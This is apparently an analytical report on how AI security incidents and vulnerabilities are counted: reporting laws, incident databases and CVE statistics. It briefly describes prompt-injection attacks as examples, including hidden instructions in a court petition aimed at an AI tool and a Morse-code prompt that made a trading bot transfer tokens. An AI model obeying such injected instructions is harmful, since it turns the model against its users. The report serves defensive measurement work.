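The penalties are small for companies of this size. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* sets a maximum of $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones. In the earlier example, getting caught cost $10 million, mostly from lawsuits and lost trust. A $1 million fine would add little to that, so the threat of public exposure probably matters more than the fine.

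California's 15 days run from when the developer discovers the incident, while the 72 hours in New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) run from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. New York's wording makes it harder to delay a report by leaving the investigation unfinished. Neither deadline starts if the company never notices the attack, and Laube and Böhme's auditor can't distinguish that case from concealment.

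Fines can also reduce the reports that companies would otherwise volunteer. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. The review covers accidents and rights violations but not attacks on AI systems, though the incentives are similar. It found that few reporting systems manage both to learn from incidents and to punish those responsible, because people who fear a fine don't come forward. American aviation has at least eight separate voluntary programmes for pilots, controllers, technicians and others. A study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the regulator's reporting systems. There is still no such outside estimate for attacks on AI systems.

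### How each new duty breaks the series

A new reporting duty abruptly changes the probability that a covered incident enters a dataset. Suppose 20 qualifying incidents happen every year, and companies voluntarily publish four of them. A law then takes effect, and companies report 15 to the regulator but publish only two, because their lawyers advise against publishing more than the law requires. The official series rises from zero to 15 and the public series falls by half, although attacker activity has not changed.

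California's reporting duty began in January 2026, so its first yearly total will have no earlier one to compare with. The California Cybersecurity Integration Center at Cal OES runs a confidential portal where developers and members of the public can submit reports, which the law exempts from public-records requests. Outsiders will see only a yearly summary, due from January 2027. Each summary covers incidents Cal OES has reviewed since the last one, so an attack in December 2026 that staff review in February will count towards a later year. Cal OES must review every developer's report but can choose whether to review one from the public, so the total will rise if it hires more staff and reviews more public reports.

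New York's reporting duty starts on 1 January 2027. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced an enforcement team in November, shortly after another state office opened registration for developers. An Illinois law also takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A developer may have to report the same incident in several states, and because the public summaries will be anonymised, readers could not remove the duplicates before adding up the totals. Reports will probably jump twice more, in December 2027 and August 2028, as Europe's high-risk rules take effect.

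The totals will probably also be tiny, so chance alone could look like a trend. Suppose four incidents occur over two years and the underlying rate never changes. There is a 31% chance that at least three fall in the second year, and a newspaper could then report that incidents had tripled.

The definitions that determine which incidents must be reported may change after a data series has started. From January 2027, a California state department must recommend every year whether to update the definition of a frontier model. If the legislature adopted Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10^25 operations, incidents involving many existing models would become reportable for the first time.

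A federal rule could reduce the number of incidents reported to California. The state's emergency office can accept a federal reporting standard that is at least as strict as California's, and developers who choose to follow it count as complying with the state's law. New York would require those developers to send it copies of their federal reports, but California's law does not. If Congress passed a suitable law and all the large developers opted for it, California's total could fall to zero even in a year when incidents doubled.

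## Incident databases built from news reports

California's first summary of reported incidents is not due until 2027, so counts of AI incidents today depend mostly on press coverage. Two large public databases collect this coverage. Volunteers and editors build the AI Incident Database (AIID), while software builds the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) from a feed of news articles. When Mengesha and colleagues compared the two in spring 2026, AIID held 1,460 incidents, while AIM held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

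### How each database makes an entry

An AIID entry starts when somebody submits a report, usually a link to a news article. Anyone can do this, but 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions that Mengesha and colleagues counted. Most contributors submit articles they happen to come across, and some set up keyword alerts or search the foreign-language press. An editor then checks whether the report describes an alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system. If the database already has the event, the editor adds the report to the existing entry. Otherwise the editor creates a new entry with a number, a title, a date and the names of those allegedly involved.

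The earliest entries in the AI Incident Database came from a research assistant who turned a list of links gathered by two other people into search terms and read the promising results on the first three pages of Google. Because this method relies on publicity, the database's *Initial Collection Methodology* advises readers to treat the contents as "public incidents".

AIM automates the process. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* lists these steps:

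1. Event Registry, a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day, groups articles about the same happening into one "event". AIM takes the events tagged with AI topics, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, using a summary of each.
3. The models classify each article separately from its text, and the event takes the most common label among its articles.
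4. Another model writes a title, a summary and details such as the country and type of harm, using three articles from highly ranked outlets.
5. The software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

The OECD gives two figures for the daily output of its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, around 10 entries and an average of 30. The higher figure fits recent growth better. The OECD's site listed about 17,048 entries in mid-September 2026, and the monitor listed about 19,660 on 5 December, an increase of about 33 a day. AIID added fewer than two entries a day between May and July.

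### Why AIM is ten times larger

Part of the gap comes from hazards (warnings about possible harm), which AIM includes and AIID mostly leaves out of its incident list. Without hazards, AIM is still six times larger than AIID.

Part of the remaining gap is a real difference in coverage, because software can read far more local news than volunteers can. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, a study of incidents involving children, took 1,143 of its 1,331 cases from AIM and 47 from AIID, after excluding duplicates and speculative stories. Incidents that appeared in both databases may have been counted under only one, so 47 could understate AIID's coverage, but probably not by enough to close a gap of 24 to one.

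The rest of the gap comes from duplicates and from stories that don't describe a single event.

#### One event, several entries

AIM adds new articles to an entry for four days after the event. The OECD warns that later articles are "likely to be misclassified as a separate event". Attacks on AI systems often come to light in stages, so they are especially likely to be counted more than once. News coverage of the Cline attack, for example, could have produced one entry when Adnan Khan published the weakness on 9 February and another after the rogue release on 17 February.

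The check for similar summaries should catch some of these duplicates, but it can miss even those recorded on the same day. On 4 December 2026, AIM recorded a fall in the price of Bitcoin twice, once as a "market crash" and once as a "sell-off". Investors feared that AI would break the cryptography that protects the currency. Two more entries in the same two days, about web browsers dropping an encryption standard and a $10 million fund for cryptographic research, came from the same wave of warnings. All four entries are hazards, and none records an attack.

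#### Trend stories as incidents

A news article about a trend can also be counted as an incident. OECD's *AI-Driven Cyberattacks and Data Breaches Highlight Security Gaps* (2026) is an AIM entry based on a survey by the security company Bitdefender. The classifier labelled it an incident on the grounds that harm had occurred, since 59.2% of respondents had experienced AI-driven social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or money). Another entry, OECD's *AI-Driven Cyber Attacks Surge Globally, Increasing Harm to Organizations* (2026), records a 70% rise in weekly cyber-attacks since 2023.

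When a news-based database records a security company's announcement that attacks are rising as an incident, the evidence becomes circular. The new entry raises a count that somebody may then cite as independent evidence of the rise.

Of 18 AIM entries dated 4 or 5 December 2026, only three describe a specific case of someone using AI to cheat or harm others: a student in an exam, a romance scammer and a clothing business accused of copying designs. Eleven are hazards, including Tesla's plans for self-driving cars and a warning from Bill Gates to the US Congress. Three cover trends or new rules, and one covers an EU investigation into earlier hacking by AI agents. None describes an actual attack on an AI system. Two days are a small sample, but they show that readers can infer little about any one kind of event from the total.

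### How past years change

AIID's editors avoid most of these problems by reading the reports, but their own searches affect the count. The database's editor describes in *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) how fake media around an election in Kosovo prompted a search of earlier local coverage. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July came from Kosovo.

That search turned what would have been a fall in recorded incidents of political influence and misinformation into a rise. The new batch had 25, up from 16 in the previous three months' additions, but would have had 11 without the 14 Kosovo cases. The earlier figure is not a reliable baseline either, because Atherton was already searching Balkan news sources then. Atherton warns readers not to take such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

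Late additions also change the totals for past years. At least 47 of the 148 incidents happened before 2026, one as far back as 2020, and at least 37 happened in 2025. According to the security firm RockCyber, the 2026 edition of Stanford University's yearly AI Index report gives 362 incidents for 2025 and 233 for 2024. If the index assigns incidents to the year they happened, this one batch would raise the 2025 figure by about 10%. To compare two years fairly, an analyst has to allow the same time for late additions to both, for example by using copies of the database saved four months after the end of each year.

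An incident database can record fewer incidents because it is short of staff or submissions, even if incidents haven't fallen. AIID took in fewer reports in 2022, which *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) attributes to limited data collection. TIME later reported that incidents of malicious actors using AI had grown eightfold since 2022. MIT's AI Incident Tracker, whose figures TIME has used, is built on AIID, so the eightfold rise probably starts from an artificially low year. The rise is too large for the low baseline to explain entirely, but a comparison starting in 2021 or 2023 would be safer.

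AIM also has a series break because the OECD replaced an older machine-learning method with the current language models in November 2024. The OECD is reclassifying earlier entries with the new method, so the totals for those years will change too.

### What one entry stands for

Mengesha and colleagues used both databases to examine whether chatbots are increasingly failing people who are thinking about suicide. They looked for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm in a US user seeking support, or failed to discourage them. The answer depended on the unit they counted.

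| Unit of count | AIID, 2024 | AIID, 2025 | AIM, 2024 | AIM, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries | 2 | 12 | 8 | 77 |
| Separate cases of individual people | 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Instances of harm | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | 1 | 4 |

The number of AIID entries rose sixfold, but the harm they described rose at least 5,000-fold. Almost all of the increase in harm came from two entries about whole populations of users. One covered OpenAI's statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other covered an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm. If OpenAI had published its statement a year earlier, much of the harm would have appeared in 2024. Three other AIID entries for 2025 were safety tests in which nobody was in danger.

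AIM's entries rose almost tenfold. After Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and stories that combined many cases, 77 entries in 2025 came down to three cases, and the table's harm count covers only those three. The number of individual cases tripled in both databases, but from a base of one or two. From OpenAI's usage figures, the researchers estimate that harmful conversations of this kind actually rose about 1.7-fold, from 2.4 million to 4 million.

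AIID's editors have found no general way to decide what counts as one incident. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, discuss a Dutch scandal in which an algorithm contributed to false accusations of benefits fraud against families. An editor could record a single incident or one for each family, and it is unclear when the harm began or ended. The editors have proposed recording repeated failures of the same system as "variants" of a known incident.

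Attacks on AI systems are also hard to count. AIID has one entry for the copying of Claude by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, though an analyst could reasonably count three campaigns. Another single entry covers attackers who used Meta's AI support bot to take over prominent Instagram accounts. If attackers used the same method on a thousand accounts next month, the number of entries might not change.

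### Media attention and shares of coverage

The people who maintain these databases acknowledge that news coverage influences what they record. Atherton explains that deepfake scams are prominent among AIID's additions because they are prominent in reporting. Chen and colleagues found that stories about robot mishaps faded after 2018, which they attribute to journalists turning to algorithms with wider social effects, such as predictive policing, and later to ChatGPT and other generative AI.

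Incident databases can also influence the news coverage they draw on. According to AIID's founder, the Guardian used the database's analysis for an article on industrial-scale deepfake fraud (McGregor, 2026, *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*). Such an article may prompt other journalists to cover the next deepfake scam and volunteers to submit it to the database.

One way to allow for growing media attention is to measure incident stories as a share of all AI news. The OECD notes on AIM's front page that incidents seem to be getting more attention but that this share has fallen. However, the share also depends on how much other AI news there is, which grows with product launches and investment deals. If incident stories rise from 100 to 150 while all AI stories rise from 1,000 to 3,000, the share falls from 10% to 5%. This could happen whether the harm caused by AI rose, fell or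 stayed the same.

OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) applies a similar method to kinds of incident, sorting AIM's reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyber-attacks, privacy and health. It finds that some themes take up a growing share of coverage, some a shrinking share, and some come and go. Because the shares add up to 100%, a surge in one theme lowers the shares of the others. If cyber-attacks account for 200 of 1,000 entries one year and 300 of 3,000 the next, their share halves although their number has risen by half. The paper measures press attention and describes its results in those terms, so policymakers can't conclude from a theme's declining share that the danger is declining.

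Shares also depend on who sorts the entries. MIT's tracker, which uses language models to classify AIID's entries, shows a clear yearly rise in the share of fraud and scams from 2021 to 2025. To check its classifications, MIT asked two experts to sort the same ten incidents. *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports their agreement on the severity of harm as 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After MIT revised its instructions, the best models did about as well as the experts or better. MIT now plans to reclassify the whole database with a new model, which will create another series break for anyone using saved figures.

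### How well the databases cover attacks on AI systems

AIID added 257 incidents between February and July 2026. About 49 were scams, most using deepfakes or cloned voices, and 20 concerned harm from chatbots. At least seven (2.7%) were attacks on AI systems. These include malicious add-ons for the OpenClaw agent, the copying of Claude, and a petition to a Brazilian labour court with hidden instructions meant to manipulate the court's AI tool.

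Attackers are far more active than that suggests. GreyNoise's decoys recorded 91,000 attack sessions. Most attempts harm nobody and never reach the news, and those that succeed seldom make good stories. A deepfake scam has a victim who will talk to a local newspaper and a celebrity whose face appears in the video. Families who sue over a chatbot create court records. When a company's assistant leaks its email, there is no such victim, celebrity or court record, and the researcher who finds the flaw usually writes a technical blog post, which AIM's news feed may not include.

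Some attacks are also hard to find because of how incidents are categorized. In 2016, users manipulated Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, into posting racist messages. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) classifies this as a security incident, but the title of AIID's entry mentions only the offensive posts, so a search of titles for attacks would miss it.

Narrower questions leave few cases to count. Mengesha and colleagues searched for one kind of misuse, data breaches caused by AI-enabled attackers at large financial firms. AIID had one matching entry for the first year and two for the second, while AIM had three and four. Verizon's figures for the whole financial sector are 927 and 1,300 breaches, but they don't show how many involved AI. The researchers concluded that they could not classify the trend. Their software does not report a direction if either year has fewer than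 three full matches. By that rule, AIID's two self-harm entries in 2024 would also be too few to report a trend.

McGregor concedes that after eight years, companies and governments have not contributed their own incident data as hoped, partly because companies fear lawsuits. Governments already have institutions for sharing information about software flaws, so McGregor advises them to begin with security incidents. If they follow that advice, coverage of attacks on AI systems could improve sooner than coverage of other harms.

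### Using the databases as a minimum

Mengesha and colleagues argue that, because so much harm goes unreported, even a database that counts some incidents twice probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. This reasoning is safer for common events, such as attempted prompt injections, than for a rare, high-profile attack, which AIM may record several times because many outlets cover it for weeks. An analyst should read the matching entries, remove the trend stories and merge the duplicates before treating the count as a lower bound.

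The number of documented attacks is only a minimum, so it can rise while the true total falls. Analysts might document three attacks in one year and ten in the next when the true numbers were 1,000 and 500. Finding the same case in both databases adds little confidence, since they draw on much of the same news.

The entries are more useful individually than in aggregate. In May 2026, according to AIID, somebody used a Morse code prompt to make a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok transfer $200,000 in crypto tokens. A developer whose filter looks for suspicious English phrases can test it against Morse code the day they read the entry, and follow its links to the original reports for details.

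## What vulnerability counts measure

The CVE catalogue has assigned standard identifiers to software flaws since 1999, and it is far more orderly than any AI incident database. Reports on AI threats often quote its totals, although for most of the flaws there is no evidence that an attacker ever used them.

### How a flaw becomes a CVE record

Usually a researcher or an employee of the software's maker finds a flaw and reports it to an authorised organisation, known as a CVE Numbering Authority. The authority decides whether the report describes a real vulnerability, reserves a number such as CVE-2025-59536, and publishes the record. MITRE, the American non-profit that keeps the catalogue, also assigns numbers. Staff at the National Vulnerability Database, a US government service, then add analysis, as *On NVD Users' Attitudes, Experiences, Hopes and Hurdles* (2024) explains. The year in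 the number is when the flaw became public or when an authority reserved the number, so counts based on that year can differ from counts based on publication date.

According to Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a dataset built from the catalogue, the authority that publishes a record is typically the maker of the affected product or an outside security organisation. Many companies therefore decide how many flaws to record in their own software. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* describes hundreds of authorities, whose staff argue over whether a report deserves a record and which reports to handle first. An authority with two employees can publish only a limited number of records a month, no matter how many flaws researchers report.

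Some flaws never get a CVE number. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) summarises research in which Google's Threat Intelligence Group notes that cloud companies often fix flaws that AI finds in their services without requesting a number. Customers have no update to install, so a public record would be of little use to them. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) adds that CVE numbers are assigned mostly to products and that some vulnerabilities fall outside the programme. A jailbreak of a hosted chatbot fits the system badly because it exploits the model's behaviour, which the company can change at any time without releasing a new version. CVE totals therefore cover the software around AI models much better than the models themselves.

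### Four biases

Steve Christey and Brian Martin, who each helped run a large vulnerability database, became tired of seeing others misuse their data. Their 2013 security conference paper, *Buying Into the Bias*, described four biases that affect every such database.

Selection bias comes from what people choose to examine. In August 2008, one researcher with a simple method for finding symlink flaws (which trick a program into following a shortcut to the wrong file) caused a spike in that category, even though programmers had not suddenly started making that mistake. More recently, half of the flaws that Google thinks AI probably discovered let an attacker run code on someone else's machine, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google's researchers think this difference largely reflects where people send AI agents, often to infrastructure and sensitive access controls, rather than a greater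 ability to find dangerous flaws. Bug bounty rules steer human researchers in a similar way.

Publication bias comes from what people choose to disclose. Christey and Martin mention a prominent researcher who had published many flaws in industrial control systems, then stopped because a new business selling that knowledge depended on keeping it private. The number of published flaws would fall as a result, even though the systems had not improved. Known flaws now go unpublished on a larger scale. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, a report by the security company VulnCheck, compares Anthropic's claim of 23,019 findings by Claude with public records from mid-2026. Anthropic's public ledger held 1,611 entries, and only 126 findings had become CVE records. If Anthropic confirmed and published all the rest in one month, the CVE catalogue would gain more entries than in any previous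 month.

Abstraction bias is Christey and Martin's term for differences in what counts as one flaw. For example, one database may give ten related flaws a single number while another gives each its own. Martin returned to the problem in jericho.blog's *What Do 2025 CVE Numbers Mean?* (2026). The CVE programme published 48,175 records in 2025, but VulnDB, a commercial database that covers every CVE record and many other flaws, counted only 44,146 flaws disclosed that year. Part of the gap exists because some of the records describe flaws from earlier years. Another part comes from researchers who "farm" CVE numbers by requesting a separate number for the same mistake in each of several near-identical copies of a hobby program.

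Measurement bias arises when people analyse or score a flaw. Christey and Martin explain that analysts often assume the worst possible impact when a disclosure is vague. Missing scores also distort comparisons over time. In Epoch AI's monthly table, 47% of the records published in January 2022 have no severity rating, compared with 2% of those published in November 2025. Between those two months, the number of records rose by about half, while the number rated high or critical more than doubled, from 554 to 1,245. Some of the additional serious flaws would probably have gone unrated in 2022.

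### New authorities and growing totals

A new numbering authority can change the whole series. The team that maintains Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, became an authority in February 2024 and began numbering thousands of bug fixes. The team says it does this because almost any bug in such central software could turn out to be a security bug, and Martin points out that the team knows some of its records do not describe real vulnerabilities. Epoch AI's figures add up to about 28,300 records in 2023 and 39,700 in 2024. Part of that 40% increase is a series break caused by one team's policy, not a change in the safety of software.

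Something similar happened in 2021, when Wordfence and Patchstack, two companies that specialise in flaws in WordPress add-ons, became authorities. Martin's annual total rose by more than 6,000 that year and fell by 591 the next.

Totals for past years also grow. In January 2013, VulnDB listed 8,822 flaws disclosed in 2012. Martin checked the 2012 figure every month for almost eight years and reports in jericho.blog's *Vulnerability Counts Are a Moving Target* that it reached 10,856. It rose because staff were still finding 2012 disclosures in old change logs and bug trackers.

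This makes it easy to miscalculate growth. When staff first compared 2011 with 2012, VulnDB's total for 2011 was 7,911, and flaws seemed to have risen by 12%. Comparing that same 2011 total with the later total for 2012 gives a rise of 37%. (Martin gives 10% and 28%, apparently by dividing by the 2012 total.) The 37% is wrong because the 2011 total had also grown since. As with the AI Incident Database, only totals of the same age are comparable, unless the analyst corrects the newer one for late reports, as epidemiologists do.

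### The surge of 2026

Vulnerability research went through something close to a natural experiment in 2026, when people began searching much harder for vulnerabilities while other factors changed much less. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find vulnerabilities by itself, and gave trusted partners access so they could check their own software. OpenAI launched a similar programme in May.

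Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports that monthly vulnerability disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, a 2.1-fold increase. Epoch AI, which counts by publication date, reports a 2.9-fold increase over the same period, from 4,275 to 12,252. Its count reached 17,223 in November, about four times its January figure.

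Installed software can't have become several times more defective in ten months, so most of the new records must describe flaws that were already there. Vendors' figures support this. The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026) reports that Oracle fixed 1,449 flaws in its July update, compared with 309 a year earlier, and that Microsoft credited AI for the record 622 flaws it fixed that month. Google's staff had found most of the flaws fixed in a recent Chrome update.

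To keep out noisy submissions, Epoch AI (2026) looked only at high- and critical-severity flaws from 21 major organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Linux. These organisations published about 2,500 such flaws in July, five times their record before the Mythos announcement. Searching increased, though Epoch AI notes that part of the rise may come from more people taking an interest in bug-hunting and not only from better tools.

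The experiment is imperfect. Kaspersky's *Exploits and vulnerabilities in Q2 2026* (2026) argues that AI tools also write faulty code, which adds new flaws to the old ones. Growth had also sped up before these tools existed. Empirical Security fitted a statistical model to monthly records since 2017 and found that the growth rate rose in October 2022. Among the 100 authorities that publish the most, only 24 had measurably sped up in the previous 18 months, while others were steady or had slowed down. A general decline in software quality would probably have shown up in more places. A surge concentrated in a minority fits better with some organisations acquiring new tools, or more staff, before others.

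### Did attackers follow?

If the number of published flaws showed what attackers were doing, the number of flaws that attackers use should have risen about as fast. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), VulnCheck and Google each count these exploited flaws. CISA keeps the US government's list, and AhnLab's *Attack Technique Trend Report for Q2 2026* (2026) gives the number of additions to it.

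| Who counts exploited flaws | Periods compared | Change in exploited flaws | Change in published flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | First half of 2026 with second half of 2025 | +10% | +45% |
| CISA | Second quarter of 2026 with second quarter of 2025 | +27% | +74% |
| Google | Monthly average for January to August 2026 with 2025 | +67% | +79% |

In the last two rows, the changes in published flaws come from Epoch AI's monthly totals. Google's 67% is the increase in exploited flaws per month, from about 11 in 2025 (127 over the year) to about 18 (141 over eight months).

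Exploited flaws grew more slowly than published ones in every row, but the size of the gap depends on the source. The gap is clear in VulnCheck's data, where the number of exploited flaws per 100 published ones fell to 1.4 from a peak of 2.7 in late 2023. The number that attackers used within 31 days of publication stayed at about 200, much as in the two previous years. In Google's data, exploitation almost kept pace with publication. Google's researchers stress that only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026 had been exploited, which is reassuring about the average flaw. The share for 2025 was about 0.27% (127 divided by that year's total), so it hardly changed while the number of exploited flaws per month rose by two-thirds.

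Publishing more flaws can also lead to more attacks. Google recorded an increase in exploited zero-days from 8 to 11 a month. Its researchers suggest that most of the growth came from n-days, which are flaws that the maker has already disclosed and fixed, and that attackers may be using AI to study the fixes. An AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers exploited the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more did so within a week.

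Attackers don't seem to exploit AI-found flaws more often than other flaws. Garrity collected 1,061 AI-found flaws and found evidence of exploitation for 14, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all flaws. With only 14 cases, though, chance alone means the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%.

#### Exploitation counts depend on detection too

A flaw can be listed as exploited only after someone notices an attack that uses it. VulnCheck (2026) reports adding 884 exploited flaws to its list in 2025, about seven times Google's 127, partly because it includes old flaws with new evidence of exploitation. About 420 of the 884 (47.7%) had 2025 identification numbers, which is still more than three times Google's figure. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which counts zero-days separately, said its 2025 figures for them cover what it tracks and may change as investigators discover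 past incidents.

Garrity found that 79 sources were the first to report exploitation of the 495 flaws that VulnCheck listed in the first half of 2026. Patchstack and Wordfence were first for 90 of them. Both companies protect WordPress sites, and a third of the exploited flaws were in WordPress and other systems for managing websites. Criminals attack such sites constantly, but Garrity notes that the jump in exploited flaws from 2024 onwards closely matches the period when WordPress security companies began issuing many more CVE records. An exploited flaw without a CVE number can't appear in these totals, so more exploitation can be counted when a company issues more numbers.

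VulnCheck runs its own decoys, which are real vulnerable machines that it monitors. These decoys recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws, and only 12 of those 61 were on CISA's list.

A case from November 2026 shows how much one company can affect counts of exploited vulnerabilities. More than 100 CVE records came out that month for OpenEMR, a free program that doctors use to keep patient records. Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, reports that VulnCheck published many of them in two batches, on 8 and 13 November, and placed vulnerable copies of OpenEMR in seven countries as decoys. The first attacks came on 9 November. Over the next 23 days, the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks from 12 internet addresses on eight flaws. VulnCheck added all eight to its list of exploited flaws, and none was on CISA's list. The attacks were real, and some intruders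 stole database passwords from the decoys. But if VulnCheck had set up decoys for a different program, it might have added none of the eight, and OpenEMR would have looked safer.

VulnCheck's 10% could overstate or understate the true rise in exploited flaws. More decoys and sources would push the count up, while a surge of new flaws could push it down by leaving investigators less time for each one. If exploited flaws really grew by 45%, as published ones did, the share that reached VulnCheck's list must have fallen by about a quarter (1.10 ÷ 1.45 ≈ 0.76). That seems unlikely for a company that was expanding its monitoring, but it is possible.

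Timing is a bigger problem, because the figures for the first half of 2026 contain few of the attacks that the surge in publication might eventually cause. Publication accelerated from March and was much higher still by autumn. For flaws that joined VulnCheck's list in the first half of the year, the median time from publication to evidence of exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. The drop may mean that attackers work faster or that more companies are watching for them. Garrity says it is too early to know whether exploitation will catch up with publication.

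### Flaws in AI products

Counts of flaws in AI products have all these problems, and they also depend on what qualifies as an AI product. Trend Micro reported the largest figure for 2025, with 2,130 records that affect AI systems, or 4.42% of all CVE records that year. Google's researchers found 2,076 flaws in AI-related software between January 2025 and August 2026, more than 1,500 of them in 2026. That leaves fewer than 600 for 2025, not much more than a quarter of Trend Micro's total.

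EngineerIT's *The number of vulnerabilities within AI services surged tenfold* (2026) reports that Kaspersky, a Russian security company, counted 935 vulnerabilities in AI services in the second quarter of 2026, ten times its figure for the last quarter of 2025. Мулько's *Эксперты зафиксировали двукратное увеличение уязвимостей в сервисах на базе ИИ* (2026) reports that Solar, another Russian security company, found 33 in the same quarter, up from 16 in the first. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) describes a specialist collection, the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID).

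| Who counts | Period | Flaws | What qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend Micro | 2025 | 2,130 | CVE records that directly affect AI systems |
| Google | January 2025 to August 2026 | 2,076 | Flaws in AI-related software, such as agent frameworks and programs that run models |
| Kaspersky | Second quarter of 2026 | 935 | Flaws in products that implement or use AI, drawn from CVE, a Russian database and GitHub's advisories |
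| Solar | Second quarter of 2026 | 33 | AI services among 681 public reports about web vulnerabilities |
| AVID | 2022 and 2023 | 40 | Flaws from the development of AI systems, submitted by contributors |

"Products that use AI" is a very broad category, and it grows every month as companies add AI features to ordinary software. If an accounting program gains a chatbot, all its later flaws could be counted, including those unrelated to the chatbot. Narrower definitions give much smaller counts. In an academic classification of CVE records from 2021 to 2025, 1.57% were judged relevant to AI and only about 0.52% adversarial, and a strict count for part of 2025 included just 13. AVID is the narrowest in another sense, because it depends on volunteers. It lists 13 vulnerabilities for 2022, 27 for 2023 and none since, but the lack of new entries does not mean that new vulnerabilities have stopped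 appearing.

#### What is behind the tenfold rise

The number of published flaws of all kinds rose by about 60% between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, which explains only a small part of Kaspersky's tenfold increase. OpenClaw, a popular new agent that also appeared in the Cline attack, explains more of it, with over 200 CVE records in the second quarter, more than a fifth of the 935. Without OpenClaw, the total is still almost eight times the earlier one.

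The rest is probably a mixture of more AI products, more researchers examining them, and weak security in hurriedly written software. Kaspersky favours the last explanation and concludes that AI developers put new functions ahead of security. That may be true, but the other two would also raise the count. Dividing the count by the number of products would help account for the first, but Kaspersky doesn't give that number.

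The typical flaw also became less serious. The number of critical flaws grew almost fivefold while the total grew tenfold, so the critical share fell from about a quarter to 13%, as one would expect if researchers were searching more thoroughly and recording minor problems too. The total counts each flaw once, whatever its severity. For example, one record from the quarter concerns Open WebUI, a chat interface, where users with read-only access to a channel could pin and unpin its messages. Another concerns OpenClaw, where a malicious link could make the program send its access token to an attacker.

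Kaspersky's *Exploits and vulnerabilities in Q1 2026* (2026) took its general figures from the CVE catalogue alone, but the next report added the Russian database and GitHub. Kaspersky warns that its figures for earlier periods may therefore differ from those it published at the time. Combining figures from successive reports, instead of taking them all from the latest one, creates a break in the series where the sources change.

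Most of these flaws are familiar types in new software. Unclassified flaws top Kaspersky's list of common types, followed by poor access control, weak login checks and injection (getting a program to treat input as commands). In Google's data, half of the 2026 flaws affect frameworks for building agents, such as Flowise and Langflow, where an attacker may be able to use prompt injection to run code. Among programs that run models, nearly a quarter of the flaws come from interfaces that require no login or from servers that attackers can trick into making requests on their behalf.

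Kaspersky (2026) inferred from the rise that the more people use AI services, "the more attempts there will be to attack them". That prediction is reasonable, but a count of flaws doesn't measure attempts. Exploited flaws are better evidence. VulnCheck listed 28 in AI products in the first half of 2026 and saw attackers target ten of them on its own decoys. Some attackers broke in through Langflow, stole credentials that were probably for services such as OpenAI and Claude, and installed programs that mine cryptocurrency. Expel, a security company that monitors more than 1,250 CVE records for AI products, puts the actual risk of exploitation at 4.2%. That is three times VulnCheck's 1.4% for all software, though the two companies may define exploitation differently, and AI products may get closer attention.

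### Which uses hold up

Much of this criticism does not apply when vulnerability counts are used to measure workload. Defenders must deal with each new record that might affect their systems, whether it exists because of worse code, better tools or a researcher padding a list, and even a duplicate takes time to recognise. For the people who process the records, the count is almost exactly their workload. Submissions to the National Vulnerability Database grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, as Greig (2026) reported for The Record, and the resulting backlog is real despite the biases in the data.

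Forecasts of the count are therefore useful for planning, but in 2026 they were far too low. A team at FIRST, an international association of security response teams, announced at mid-year that records were running 46% above its forecast and would reach about 66,000, according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026). By late September other experts projected 96,000, but Epoch AI's total had passed 106,000 by the end of November.

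An ordinary company's patching work grows more slowly than the vulnerability count. SANS, which trains security staff, reminded readers in July that they still owned the same number of Microsoft products. One update can fix hundreds of flaws, so the number of updates better predicts the hours a company will need. A company can also save work by first fixing the flaws that attackers already use.

Defenders also argue, and are partly right, that the counts track the attack surface, meaning all the places where an attacker could get in. A flaw in software that a company runs is a way in until somebody installs the fix, and attackers evidently exploit n-days quickly. But a CVE record doesn't show how many machines have the flaw. The Ollama flaw that exposed roughly 300,000 servers counts once, and so does a flaw in a hobby program that nobody uses. Scans for machines that are still vulnerable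 would measure the attack surface far better.

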